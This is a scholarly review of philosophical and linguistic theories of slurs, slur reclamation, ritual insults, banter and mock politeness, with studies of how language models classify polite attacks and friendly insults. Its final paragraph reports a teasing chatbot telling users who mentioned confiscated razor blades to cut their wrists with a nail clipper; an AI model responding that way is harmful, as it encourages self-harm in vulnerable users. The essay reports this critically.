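Diaz-Legaspe, Liu and Stainton (2019), in *Slurs and register*, do treat the difference between a slur and a neutral word for the same group as part of the language, but as a rule about use. "Poop" and "feces" stand for the same thing but suit different occasions, and Spanish has a respectful and an informal word for "you". Linguists call such differences register. On this account, the English lexicon marks most slurs as slang and vulgar, and every slur as impolite and derogatory. Because the marking isn't a description,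 the account explains why nobody can find a satisfying paraphrase for a slur. For example, "There are Chinese people in Toronto and I despise the Chinese" doesn't capture what the first half would convey with a slur in place of "Chinese people". And if a slur meant that the speaker despises the group, it would sound repetitive to use the slur and then state that one despises them, but it doesn't.

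The account also makes sense of cases where a recent immigrant uses a slur without having learned its register. Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues think this ignorance reduces the offence but doesn't eliminate it. The account has more trouble explaining differences between slurs for the same group, because two words can carry the same four labels and still differ greatly in force. On this account, a learner needs something like a dictionary's usage label, which is easier for a model to acquire than what the other theories require. But knowing that a word is marked as derogatory isn't enough to tell whether a particular speaker is using it to derogate someone.

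Eric Swanson locates the offence outside the conversation. On his account, a slur cues an ideology (a connected set of beliefs, habits and practices) and makes it easier for people to think and act within it. A slur's harm depends on how harmful the ideology is, so slurs for a dominant group are usually weak. Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues call words like "kraut" retaliation slurs, because the people they target were, if anything, would-be oppressors. The mildness of these words fits Swanson's account, but if they reflect little oppression, something else must make them derogatory. To judge a slur's harm this way, a learner would need to know a society's history and present inequalities. These may appear in the training text, but mostly in documents where the slur never occurs.

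### Taboo

Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore proposed in 2013 that slurs are simply prohibited words, and that saying one offends because it breaks the prohibition. The theory's great strength is that it explains why a quoted slur still offends without needing a theory of meaning, since a ban on saying a word covers quoting it too. Rinner and Hieke (2021) reply in *Slurs under quotation* that theories of derogatory content can also explain this. As Jeshion summarises their proposal, a quoted slur reminds hearers of its content, and the reminder is unpleasant enough to offend.

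The experiments count against a strict version of the taboo theory. If reporters break the same ban as everyone else, reports of slurs should offend as much as direct use, but participants found reports milder. The theory also doesn't explain why Cepollaro and colleagues found slurs milder when reported in direct speech than in indirect speech, since the banned word appears in both. A defender could reply that some breaches are worse than others, but would then need to explain why, and the likely explanation is what the speaker is doing with the word.

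A ban also cannot explain derogation. In Jeshion's example, two homophobic friends derogate their victim even though neither friend respects any prohibition and the victim knows of none. Bostonians who used "Monday" as code for Black people derogated them with a word nobody had banned.

Moreno and Pérez-Navarro worry that even harmless occurrences of slurs help make the words normal in other contexts. This effect may justify a ban, but it doesn't explain why a word offended people before anyone prohibited it.

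A learner that had to learn only the prohibition on slurs could use a list of the prohibited words and the people allowed to use them. A keyword filter works roughly this way, but without the exemptions, and it would treat a slur in a history lesson the same as one in a threat.

### Sound and spelling

Lepore has since given up the taboo theory. In *Inflammatory Language*, he and Una Stojnić argue that the sting of a slur belongs to some of its articulations, the particular sounds and spellings people use to produce it, rather than to its meaning or even to the word itself. History and culture have attached loosely connected bad associations to those forms, and anyone who produces the forms can trigger them.

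Their main evidence comes from cases where someone used an expression that merely resembles a slur, without using or even mentioning the slur itself. In 1999 a White aide to the mayor of Washington used an old word for "stingy" that sounds like the n-word but is historically unrelated to it, and a Black colleague complained. In 2020 a professor in Los Angeles explained that Mandarin speakers fill pauses with a word for "that", which also sounds like the n-word. Students were upset even though he had said which word of which language he was about to pronounce. An Australian advertisement for Krispy Kreme replaced letters in "congratulations" with doughnuts, which made part of the word look like a slur, and the company apologised.

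Conversely, a single word is sometimes offensive in only some of its forms. Chinese writers could once choose among several identically pronounced characters for the names of certain peoples, and only those containing a component meaning "beast" were insulting. English speakers soften a slur by replacing letters with asterisks, and many distinguish the "-a" and "-er" forms of the n-word. These cases are better evidence than the soundalikes because the word stays the same while its effect changes with the spelling.

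Jeshion's main objection is that Stojnić and Lepore assume a single mechanism must explain every kind of offence. They show that contempt can't explain the Mandarin case and conclude that expressive theories fail. But an expressive theory can explain derogation by the word's meaning, and other kinds of offence by stereotypes, memories of oppression, broken taboos or mere resemblance. Jeshion adds that outrage over soundalikes is exceptionally rare for any slur but the n-word, and that it's hardly surprising if things that resemble offensive acts sometimes offend. On this view, soundalikes are a side issue, and a theory of slurs shouldn't be built around them.

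Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, accepts much of the case against theories that locate the offence in a word's meaning, but still wants to locate it in the word. She argues that a word's history makes it a slur. Typically, others imposed the name on the group under conditions of oppression, and people who approve of those conditions have gone on using it. Sounds and spellings offend because people recognise them as forms of that word. Antony gives the example of the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who was stopped by a New York policeman for lighting his pipe on the way out of the subway. The policeman said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he'd have to let everyone. Morgenbesser asked, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The policeman heard "Kant" as "cunt" and arrested him. If he had known which word Morgenbesser was using, he might not have been offended,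 even though the sound would have been the same.

Antony also points out that "Draco called you a you-know-what" would probably hurt Hermione, although the speaker never says the slur. And after a group reclaims a slur, its members may welcome the word from one another and still resent it from an outsider who pronounces it identically, so the difference can't lie in the sound. Hom similarly objects that "Monday" sounds nothing like the n-word but worked as a substitute for it among people who knew the code.

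Stojnić and Lepore anticipate the point about recognition. They say that everyone in the Mandarin case knew which word the professor was pronouncing, so the students hadn't mistaken it for a slur. They compare a badly mispronounced slur to a punch that misses, where the target may resent the attempt but doesn't feel the blow. On reclamation, they hold that associations vary with the hearer and the circumstances, but, as Hom complains, they don't say which circumstances produce which associations. The Croatian Journal of Philosophy published their summary in a 2025 symposium, with comments by Jeshion, Hom, Antony and Matthew Stone but no reply from them. Stone, in *Articulations and associations*, is the most sympathetic of the four and agrees that articulations matter, especially to the causal and social effects of language.

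The objection about identical pronunciation matters most for a language model, which receives strings of characters. A model that had learned a string's associations might know why an innocent adverb makes people wince, but it couldn't use those associations to tell the two greetings apart. It would therefore still have more to learn about a slur's offence.

### Learning a slur without knowing it is one

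Antony also describes how people learn slurs. In North Carolina, a neighbour told her and her husband, who is Jewish, about a good deal he had made, using a phrase for bargaining in which "Jew" is a verb. The neighbour's face changed as he said it. He had known the phrase for years as "just what we called it" and had never connected it with Jewish people. Antony herself grew up saying "gyp" for cheating, which she would have spelled with a J, unaware that it came from a name for the Roma.

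She saw the opposite mistake at a summer day camp in Boston. When the Black eight-year-olds were angry with her, they called her a slur for White people. The White children called her the n-word, although she is White. They had apparently learned that the word was an insult but not that it targets Black people.

Antony uses such cases against theories that put contempt or derogation in a slur's meaning, because people use the words without knowing of either. Jeshion can reply that the theory covers only speakers who fully understand the slur. Either way, the cases show that people who pick up a slur from the speech around them can learn only part of it, and that their ordinary use of the word may not reveal the gap. The neighbour, for example, used his expression correctly to talk about prices. A model that had learned a slur only from how people use it could have the same kind of gap, and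 would need other evidence to fill it, such as complaints about the word or accounts of its history.

Whether a word offends can also change quickly. In 1968, by Antony's account, more than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred the name "Negro". By 1974 most preferred "Black", after activists had argued that the older name implied inferiority. The older word's sound and the people it referred to hadn't changed. A learner trained only on texts from before 1966 would have classed "Negro" as the respectful choice and would have had no evidence in those texts that this would change.

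## How reclaimed slurs work

In the 1980s "queer" was a common and harmful slur for gay and transgender people, but universities now have departments of Queer Studies. Black Americans have used the n-word in a friendly way for much longer, yet most outsiders still cannot say it without causing offence. An account of how slurs are reclaimed has to explain why everyone can now use "queer" while the friendly use of the n-word is still limited to the group.

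### Two histories

In *Slur Reclamation*, Jusińska (2021) takes the history of "queer" from the linguist Robin Brontsema. Activists began to reclaim the word in the 1980s and early 1990s, when anti-gay crime was rising. At New York's 1990 Pride parade, they handed out "Queers Read This", a flyer written partly by members of Queer Nation. The flyer urged readers to take up the word as a form of resistance and called straight people the enemy. The activists wanted a name under which everyone with a non-normative sexuality or gender could join forces, rather than another synonym for "gay and lesbian".

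The word then spread in ways they had not planned. According to *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024), academics were the first outsiders to use it with the gay community's approval, in phrases such as "queer theory". Television series such as *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy* used it as a fashionable word for "gay". Today it is mostly an umbrella term for people who aren't heterosexual or whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. Jusińska thinks the confrontational sense was bound to fade, because a word that everybody accepts can't be revolutionary. Something similar happened to "Black", which activists meant as a challenge but White people adopted as a plain replacement for "Negro".

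Jusińska's account of the n-word relies on the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman. White people used the word fairly neutrally from the 16th century, and it became a slur in the 19th, as the abolition movement grew and more Black Americans gained their freedom. Meanwhile, enslaved people had developed their own use of the word, unknown to their enslavers, for someone who was struggling to survive. A sense of solidarity grew out of this use. In the late 20th century, hip-hop artists and fans made the friendly use widely known, with the ending "-a" instead of "-er". Outsiders now recognise that use but have mostly not adopted it, and as Chance and colleagues point out, white supremacists still use the word as a weapon.

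Wide use by outsiders doesn't prove that a group has reclaimed a word. Chance and colleagues contrast the b-word, which now appears in the names of restaurants and a lip balm, with the f-word. American entertainment used the f-word freely in the early 2000s because casual homophobia was normal. It became less acceptable in the mid-2010s as queer people became more visible. A model trained on text from 2003 could have classified the f-word as reclaimed when it was only tolerated.

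### Pride, camaraderie and a second meaning

In a 2020 paper that Jusińska summarises, Robin Jeshion calls the two patterns pride reclamation and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word while expressing pride in belonging, and publicly present it as a fitting name for themselves, as with "queer" and "Black". In insular reclamation, members use the word to express camaraderie in the face of oppression and do not offer it to outsiders, the main example being the n-word. Jeshion infers that a group that adopts a slur as its public name tacitly authorises others to use it, whereas camaraderie based on shared experience of discrimination excludes people who haven't had that experience.

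On her account, a reclaimed slur acquires a second meaning in four stages:

1. A convention governs the word, which people use to derogate the group.
2. Some speakers depart from the convention, often to change the attitudes behind it.
3. Others imitate them, with or without a political aim.
4. A new convention takes hold. It can exist alongside the old one, as with the n-word, or replace it, as with "gay".

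The first speakers to reclaim a slur have to show that they mean something new by it. In pride reclamation, they do this through open statements, intonation and gesture, and by being visible where others expect silence. Insular reclamation starts much like mock insults between friends. Speakers use the slur ironically, and once enough of them do so, the ironic use becomes a convention and the word simply expresses fellowship.

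The b-word doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Jeshion classifies it as insular, but Chance and colleagues report that people of all genders use it, both for friends and for enemies. Outsiders evidently sometimes adopt a reclaimed word without the group's permission.

### Echoing the bigot

Claudia Bianchi argued in 2014 that reclaimed uses of a slur can be explained without giving the word a second meaning. She compares them to saying "lovely weather" in a downpour, where the speaker repeats a thought that someone else might have had and shows by tone that it is absurd. In her example, which Jusińska discusses, two gay friends are talking about a new colleague, and one says he's sure that Tom is an f-word. The speaker asserts that Tom is gay, but he only echoes the idea that gay men deserve contempt, and his friend understands that he rejects it. His attitude could range from playful mockery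 to fierce condemnation.

Jeshion objects that an ironic echo leaves the hostile meaning intact, so the theory can't explain how "queer" lost that meaning. Bianchi accepts that "gay" and "queer" no longer echo anything, but says that widespread echoing can eventually change what a word means. Jusińska therefore treats the two accounts as describing different stages. Members of the group first echo the slur, then identify with the defiant echo and call themselves by the word, and only this second step starts a new convention.

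Some evidence from the campaign to reclaim "queer" supports that order. Jeshion describes pride reclamation as direct and sincere, with mockery of bigots optional. However, an anonymous activist text from 1990, quoted by Bianchi, calls the word "a sly and ironic weapon we can steal from the homophobe's hands". One text can't show how most people used the word, but at least some early reclaimers saw irony as central to reclaiming it.

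### Why outsiders can't just borrow the meaning

Outsiders can't use a reclaimed slur in its friendly sense. This is puzzling if the slur simply has two meanings, since anyone can use "bank" for a financial institution or for the side of a river. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, answers that the friendly meaning contains the word "we", which an outsider can't use to refer to the group.

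The groups a speaker belongs to limit what the speaker can mean by "we". Only a woman can say "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" and be talking about women in general. Ritchie applies this to "I'm going out with my b-words tonight", which has a hostile reading and a reclaimed one. On both, the speaker is going out with some women. The hostile reading also conveys that they are despicable for being women, while the reclaimed reading conveys that "we women are laudable for being women". A man who tries to express the reclaimed reading presupposes that he is a woman, so the attempt fails, and hearers will probably take the hostile reading instead.

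Ritchie chooses "we" over "I" because a woman can use the word to praise women while thinking little of herself. "We" also suits a practice meant to express solidarity. But Ritchie sets aside words like "queer", which anyone can use in the reclaimed sense. To cover their history, Ritchie would need to add that a word's meaning can lose the "we" as outsiders adopt it, and explain what causes that loss.

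Luvell Anderson analyses the restriction in terms of communities of practice, groups of people who pursue a shared endeavour and develop common beliefs, values and ways of talking. Jusińska uses this idea to explain how one slur can have several reclaimed meanings at once. African Americans and American LGBT activists each include many such communities, and a use that is routine in one may be unknown in another. On this view, the restriction depends on whether a speaker takes part in the practice, and race or sexuality is only a rough guide to that.

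### Hard cases

The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argues that some friendships between a Black and a White person properly entitle the White person to use the n-word. Ritchie offers two explanations of how this could work. Either the friend counts as a member of the group during that conversation, or the friend's words literally carry the slur's hostile sense but everyone present understands that no insult is meant. Ritchie leans slightly towards the first, but it is odd to say that a man counts as a woman during a conversation. Bianchi's account explains such cases more easily, because it treats group membership as strong evidence that a speaker rejects the bigot's view, and a trusted friend in a controlled setting can supply other evidence. Strangers who overhear the word would not have that evidence. On Anderson's view, years of taking part in a community's talk might count for more than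 permission from one member.

All four accounts allow for a group member using the slur as an attack, since none of them says that belonging to the group forces a speaker to be friendly. Ritchie thinks hearers use tone, topic and the relationship between the speakers to decide which meaning applies, as they do with any ambiguous word. Bianchi can say that a contemptuous tone outweighs the evidence of membership. Anderson thinks that when a Black speaker uses the n-word negatively, the attitude expressed differs from a bigot's, a point Ritchie mentions in passing. If he is right, two meanings are too few, and a label that only separates "reclaimed" from "derogatory" puts a quarrel within a community in the same class as a racist attack.

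Suppose a White passer-by sings a rap lyric that contains the n-word. Ritchie's "we" might still refer to the songwriter's group, just as the "I" in a love song need not refer to the singer. Bianchi could say that the passer-by echoes a friendly use instead of a hostile one. So neither account implies that the passer-by derogates anyone, yet many people would object. Jeshion can attribute their objection to the broken taboo, whatever the singer meant. Swanson (2015) argues in *Slurs and Ideologies* that speakers who use a word normally imply that it is acceptable to use it. On that view, the passer-by implies that White people may sing the word, and listeners can reject this without suspecting any contempt. Jusińska describes the underlying mistake, which is that outsiders correctly hear a friendly use but wrongly take it as an invitation to use the word themselves.

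The writer Jabari Asim argued in 2007 that Black people who embrace the language of their own dehumanisation shackle themselves to White delusions. Kennedy had already argued that self-hatred is an implausible explanation for why many assertive, politically progressive Black Americans say the n-word, and that they see themselves as using it in defiance. Ritchie leaves the dispute open and assumes that reclamation can succeed. Anderson's account partly explains the disagreement, because it allows that Asim, who is Black, may not take part in a practice that other Black Americans share. But Asim understands that practice, and he can accept that a greeting containing the word is friendly and still have a reason to object to it. An account of what the speaker meant therefore can't settle whether he should be offended.

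Some hearers don't recognise the friendly intent. The philosopher Cassie Herbert argues that the audience's understanding then determines what the speaker has done, and that a failed attempt at reclamation reinforces the norms it was meant to undermine. Jusińska agrees that this happens but thinks it is more common for sympathetic outsiders to realise that the speaker isn't being hateful, miss the defiance, and take the word as a neutral description. If that misunderstanding is repeated often enough, it becomes the word's new meaning, which is roughly what Jusińska thinks happened to "queer".

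### Experiments on self-labelling

In 2013, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested what happens when people call themselves by a slur for their own group. Ritchie reports that people who did so felt more powerful, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. The slur also seemed less negative afterwards.

Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) describes more recent work by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang. In seven studies, they compared people who say "I'm a [slur]" with people who say "I'm not a [slur]". Across the studies, observers rated the slur as less negative when the person reclaimed it, but they also found that person less likeable and less deserving of a job or promotion. In one study, participants imagined coming across a Latino man's post on X. Another used an invented slur for an invented ethnic group, so that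 participants had no existing feelings about the word.

In a more realistic study, participants believed they were chatting live with someone called Minji, who mentioned a personal blog whose title either reclaimed or rejected a slur for Asian people. Those who saw the reclaiming title were less willing to have Minji lead the next task. Across the studies, the backlash came mainly from observers who believed most strongly that existing social hierarchies are fair. The researchers think reclaiming a slur shows the group taking control of the word, which weakens it as a weapon and threatens people who like things as they are.

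These studies reach the same conclusion about the word as Galinsky's, but they aren't an independent replication, because Whitson and Wang belong to the same circle of researchers. They also test only part of reclamation, the public statement "I'm a [slur]," which is close to what Jeshion calls pride reclamation. The results may not carry over to a greeting between friends. And because the studies compare claiming the slur with rejecting it, they can't show that reclaiming a word is better than leaving it alone.

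*Word norms and measures of linguistic reclamation for LGBTQ+ slurs* (Edmondson, 2022) surveyed 155 British English speakers, most of them recruited through the social media pages of LGBTQ+ groups. They rated 41 slurs from 1 to 5 for properties such as offensiveness, and said how often they and other people used each word positively, about themselves or about someone else. On average, they rated the slurs with more positive use as less offensive, less negative and less taboo. Who was doing the reclaiming made little difference, since the different measures of positive use shared over 80% of their variance.

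Edmondson notes that reclamation may soften a slur, or that people may reclaim slurs that have already softened. Respondents rated the words without a speaker or sentence, so the ratings describe a slur's general reputation, not how offensive people find a friendly use of it.

Edmondson also ran 1,722 comparisons between groups of survey respondents and found 378 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about 86 at the usual 5% threshold. The most common differences were by sexual identity. Non-heterosexual respondents reported more reclamation wherever the two groups differed on it, and heterosexual respondents generally rated the words more offensive. The one exception was a slur for transgender people, which non-heterosexual respondents found more offensive than heterosexual respondents did. Gay and bisexual people are in-group speakers for many of these words, but most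 of them are not transgender.

None of these studies examined how people understand a reclaimed slur as they hear or read it. The conference talk *Don't you know that you're toxic?* presents the first evidence on this, according to its abstract. Reclaimed use substantially weakened a slur's force but did not remove it, and the weakening appeared while people were still taking in the sentence. This timing is hard to reconcile with any theory that people first register an insult and only afterwards work out that it was ironic. The remaining force is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that a reclaimed slur has a separate, harmless meaning, unless hearing a word in one sense also brings the other to mind.

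### What the speaker's membership contributes

The accounts give group membership three different jobs, and each asks something different of a learner.

| Role of membership | Account | What a reader can't tell without knowing the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the meaning | Ritchie | What the sentence says |
| Condition of permission | Jeshion, on insular reclamation | Whether the speaker was entitled to say it |
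| Evidence of intent | Bianchi | Possibly nothing, if other evidence is clear |

On Ritchie's account, a model that receives "I'm going out with my b-words tonight" from an unknown author can't determine which meanings were available to that author. If group membership is instead a condition for permission to use the word, the model may well recognise a friendly use from the surrounding text, and it needs the author's identity only to judge whether others would object. On Bianchi's account, identity is one clue among several, and a long, affectionate exchange could replace it.

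One can separate these possibilities by holding the speaker's friendliness fixed and varying only the group. If membership were merely evidence of intent, it should stop mattering once everyone present knows that the speaker means well. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt judge a warm greeting with the n-word more offensive from a White friend than from a Black one, which suggests that membership still matters. Bianchi can reply that other people might overhear, but that doesn't explain the difference in a private conversation. However, the ranking is about offence, and a White friend can overstep without disparaging anyone. Membership may therefore serve as evidence of whether a speaker is derogating someone, and as permission that affects whether hearers have reason to be offended. If so, a model that can't identify who wrote a post could still judge derogation well but judge offence badly.

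Permission also depends on the word and when it is used. Knowing that an author is straight does little to help a reader interpret "queer" in a university prospectus today, but it would have helped a good deal in 1985. A field in a user's profile also doesn't always establish whether they belong to the community. Herbert and the philosopher Quill Kukla, whom Bianchi cites, argue that reclaiming a word partly involves working out where a community's boundaries lie, and that no stable rules determine who is the right person to say it.

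## Friendly insults and polite attacks

Friends often insult each other without using slurs, and people can hurt each other with polite words. Linguists call a friendly insult mock impoliteness, or banter, when both sides understand that the speaker doesn't mean it as an attack. They call an attack made in polite words mock politeness. A model that had learned only which words are rude would misjudge both.

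### Why an absurd insult is safe

Schwegler (2007), in *Black Ritual Insulting in the Americas*, describes a Black American game called the dozens, sounding or snapping, in which players trade insults, typically about each other's mothers or other relatives. Labov (1972), in *Rules for ritual insults*, studied how players in Harlem distinguish a move in this game from a real attack. His rule covers remarks about a player or the player's family in front of an audience. Such a remark is a ritual insult if the person addressed believes two things:

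1. The speaker doesn't think the remark is true.
2. The speaker expects the person addressed to know that it isn't true.

If the remark is obviously untrue, the listener hears an exaggeration of the form "your father is so bad in some way that this absurd thing is true of him". The right response is another insult, preferably a funnier one. If the remark might be true, it is a personal insult, and people respond with denials or excuses.

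In one session that Labov recorded, a boy called Boot said that David's father had teeth growing out of his behind. Nobody could believe this, and Boot knew that David knew it, so both conditions held. David had nothing to deny and answered with a similar absurdity about Boot's father. Later David said that at least his own father didn't stutter. Boot's father did stutter, so Boot couldn't assume that David thought the remark false. Boot stopped playing and asked what it mattered if his father stuttered. Then he mocked David's father for his grey hair, which was also real, and David explained that his father was old.

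The remark about the stutter was worded more mildly than the other one. A model could work out from general knowledge that nobody has teeth there, but it would need to know about Boot's family to recognise the remark about the stutter as an attack.

However, falsehood isn't a reliable sign of play everywhere. *The boundary between play and nonplay in black verbal dueling* (Kochman, 1983) disputes Labov's exclusion of personal insults from the game. *Appendix II. The Discourse of Disputation* describes busin, a Guyanese contest that begins when one woman has slighted another of equal social standing. The two reveal increasingly embarrassing details about each other until one declines to go on. The accusations have to be true or at least plausible, so the women must know each other or have heard the rumours. Busin is hardly friendly, but it shows that an exchange of insults can follow strict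 rules and still depend on truth.

### Banter

In 1983 the linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed a "banter principle", under which people show solidarity by saying something obviously rude and obviously untrue. The hearer reasons that the speaker can't mean the rude remark and must intend something friendly. Trudgill, also a linguist, describes banter as pretending to be rude to reinforce group solidarity. The pretence works because people who are sure of each other don't need to be polite.

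Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025), in *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, define impoliteness as a negative attitude towards behaviour that conflicts with what someone expects, wants or thinks right in that situation. By this definition, insults between friends who expect them needn't offend, because they don't conflict with those expectations.

But they reject the common view that rudeness depends only on context. People can judge how rude an expression is without any context, and they could hardly work it out every time they heard it. Expressions become conventionally rude when people often use them in rude situations. "You" followed by a noun is so strongly associated with insults that even "you linguist" sounds like one. Culpeper and colleagues searched 11.5 million words of British conversation for formulas such as insults, threats and dismissals,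 and three people judged whether the contexts were impolite. Five kinds of formula were strongly associated with impoliteness, including insults like "you moron" and orders to shut up. Taboo words didn't seem to strengthen the association, although the evidence was weak.

A language model is well suited to learning associations like these, because they come from how often expressions occur in certain situations. It would then correctly treat "you moron" as an insult in most conversations but misjudge it among friends.

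In a 2012 study of banter among British and Australian speakers, Michael Haugh and Derek Bousfield distinguish jocular mockery, in which a speaker playfully belittles something about the target, from jocular abuse, in which the speaker uses a conventionally offensive label. In their view, a remark is mock impoliteness because the people involved evaluate it that way, for instance by laughing or insulting the speaker back. The reply may therefore be the best evidence that an insult was friendly.

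### "Reading" among drag performers

Drag queens call their witty put-downs of each other "reading". McKinnon's *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* applies Haugh and Bousfield's framework to the backstage talk of four drag queens. Outsiders could easily mistake their remarks for real attacks, but the performers valued them as a way of "building a thick skin" against hostility from both LGBT and non-LGBT people.

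This practice is more useful if the remark is true, since a heckler will pick on something real. Heiner's *Reading is Fundamental*, a student study of the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*, found that reads usually target real traits, such as someone's clothes, makeup or face. Most reads still got laughs, often including the target's. When Jinkx Monsoon compared Detox's face to a chicken, Detox laughed and made a chicken noise. Under Labov's rule, that remark would be a personal insult.

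Delivery seems to show that these insults are playful. Two contestants mocked the same queen's teeth, and the one who made an exaggerated, clever joke got laughs, while the other's short remark without wordplay did not. The evidence from television is limited because contestants win the reading challenge by getting laughs and have reason to look like good sports on camera. McKinnon's backstage recordings avoid that problem but cover only four people. Some of the wordplay is still present in writing, though Perspective API has given many drag queens' tweets high toxicity scores.

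### How a polite remark becomes an attack

Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, define mock politeness as impoliteness that hearers infer from a mismatch between polite words and the situation, or between parts of what the speaker says. In one of their examples, a man arrives late for dinner and a friend says that his presence is a huge mark of respect for the barbecue restaurant.

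Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, take a more hostile example from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. A consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on being "truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days". A hearer can find the attack as follows:

1. The words are a congratulation, which would normally honour the rival.
2. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited her.
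3. Praising how quickly she conceived draws attention to this, and the speaker must realise it.
4. The speaker is therefore asking whether the child is really the Emperor's.

The Empress understands the insult and cannot smile, while a less astute consort takes the remark as sincere praise. The speaker can deny intending an insult because each word was kind. Unlike a ritual insult, which is safe because nobody could believe it, this remark hurts because what it implies might be true.

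Taylor (2015), in *Mock Politeness in English and Italian*, examined about 96 million words from a British and an Italian online forum and found that mock politeness is more varied than theorists had expected and can't be equated with sarcasm. Taylor discusses "HTH" ("hope that helps") as a form of mock politeness that has become conventional. A model could learn a fixed formula like that from frequency alone, but to understand the consort's congratulation it would have to make the whole inference.

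### Two tests of language models

*The Mask of Civility* asked six language models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. About three-fifths of the dialogues were authentic, from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 91% across models and prompts. With only basic instructions, GPT-5.1 scored 81% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 86%. Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Kimi K2, which tended to mistake mock politeness for real politeness.

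Definitions from linguistics alone improved the accuracy of three of the six models, lowered it for two and made no difference to the sixth. Definitions together with examples improved it for five. The paper concludes that giving models the definitions significantly improves their accuracy, but each percentage point is a single dialogue, so most of the differences are too small to mean much.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one dialogue, an interviewer asks an actor whether he would play an ugly character, and the actor laughs and says of course he would. Zhang and colleagues label this mock politeness, but a model that called it polite wouldn't obviously have misunderstood the exchange. The remark about the barbecue restaurant could be affectionate teasing, but the test has no label for that.

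*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* is larger, with 1,592 questions about *Empresses in the Palace*. The answers come from 47 hours of video in which an analyst explains the dialogue line by line. For about two-thirds of the questions, a podcast about the series or the original novel also supports the answer. Some questions ask what the speaker really intends, what a particular listener privately concludes, or whether the remark is polite, mock polite or openly impolite. Others ask the model to describe every listener's reaction in its own words, and another language model grades the description. The table gives scores in percent on the 791 public questions for a few of the models tested.

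| Model | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | All listeners' reactions | Type of politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 66.1 | 67.5 | 27.4 | 67.9 | 56.7 |

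Guessing would score 25% on the first two kinds of question and 33% on questions about the type of politeness. The strongest models usually identify a polite remark as an attack, but do worse at describing who notices and how they react. Part of that difference may come from the format, because writing a full description is harder than choosing from a list.

Neither study tested ordinary people on its questions, so the scores don't measure how far models are from human performance. Many viewers would probably miss some of the barbs that the commentator explains.

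Kang and colleagues also checked whether models could correctly answer every multiple-choice question about the same line. GPT-5 got 53% of the answers right on average, but got every answer right for only 28% of the lines. They take such results to show that coherent understanding of a scene is rare. One would expect about 28% from two unrelated questions, since 0.53 × 0.53 is about 0.28. GPT-5 was apparently hardly more likely to answer a question correctly when it had answered another about the same line correctly, which would be surprising if it had based its answers on a single interpretation of the scene.

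### What training changed

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 338 worked explanations drawn from the commentary. Each explanation listed the evidence, the mismatch between emotion and words, which of the listeners understood, the speaker's intention and the answer. This training raised the model's accuracy on the public multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 52.3%. A round of reinforcement learning raised it to 55.7%. Further rounds, with extra practice on questions the model sometimes got right, raised it to 67.0%, about the same as the much larger Kimi K2.6.

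On a separate test, the first stage of training brought the model to 62%, and to about 57% even when placeholders replaced the written reasoning. When the content of the explanations was shuffled, the gain was only 2.8 points. The model therefore needed correct examples, but much of what it learned seems to have come from their answers and format. This somewhat supports the view that people can teach a model such distinctions by example, without stating a rule.

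When the researchers added a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt, all three models they tried did worse, by 4.6 to 15.8 points. An excerpt from the expert's commentary raised the score of one of them, Gemma 4, from 65.7% to 85.2%, but the excerpt explained what the speaker meant, so it partly gave away the answer.

It is less clear how far the learning extends beyond this drama. The separate test used different episodes but the same characters and palace. Changing the characters' names hardly affected the trained model, so it hadn't simply memorised who was spiteful. Its F1 for detecting sarcasm rose only from 0.28 to 0.31 on English texts it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy on general questions about implied meaning in Chinese rose by less than one point. Its descriptions of listeners' reactions also hardly improved, even though the explanations had stated which listeners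 understood each remark.

### Thin evidence on friendly insults

No comparable test of friendly insults seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is probably *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which collected indirect and playful comments from Chinese social media and used eight language models to help write 4,735 multiple-choice questions about them. The same models averaged 68.7% on questions that other models had written, and the best scored 81.4%. People scored 90.8% on a random sample of 300 questions.

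The ranking of the models is hard to interpret, because a small version of Qwen 3.5 came first, well ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and scores depended heavily on which model had written the question. The individual mistakes are more informative. Someone wrote "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across" under an advertisement for a religious visa that stressed how much money applicants needed. GPT-5.5 interpreted this as serious moral criticism, but Hong and colleagues think the writer was mainly amused. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when it interpreted a sneer about a lawyer with Down syndrome as praise. Few of the comments in the test are insults between friends, so it shows that models can misjudge how serious a joke is, but does not measure how often they misjudge banter.

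Studies of moderation suggest that software often flags harmless rudeness. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), GPT flagged the YouTube comment "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which human reviewers didn't consider an attack. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes a new insult detector, built partly because existing ones flagged many comments that annotators didn't consider insulting. Neither study counted banter separately.

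A joking tone can also hide harm. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined a teasing Chinese chatbot. Perspective API rated its replies low for toxicity and insult, but when users complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades, the chatbot told them they could cut their wrists with a nail clipper instead.

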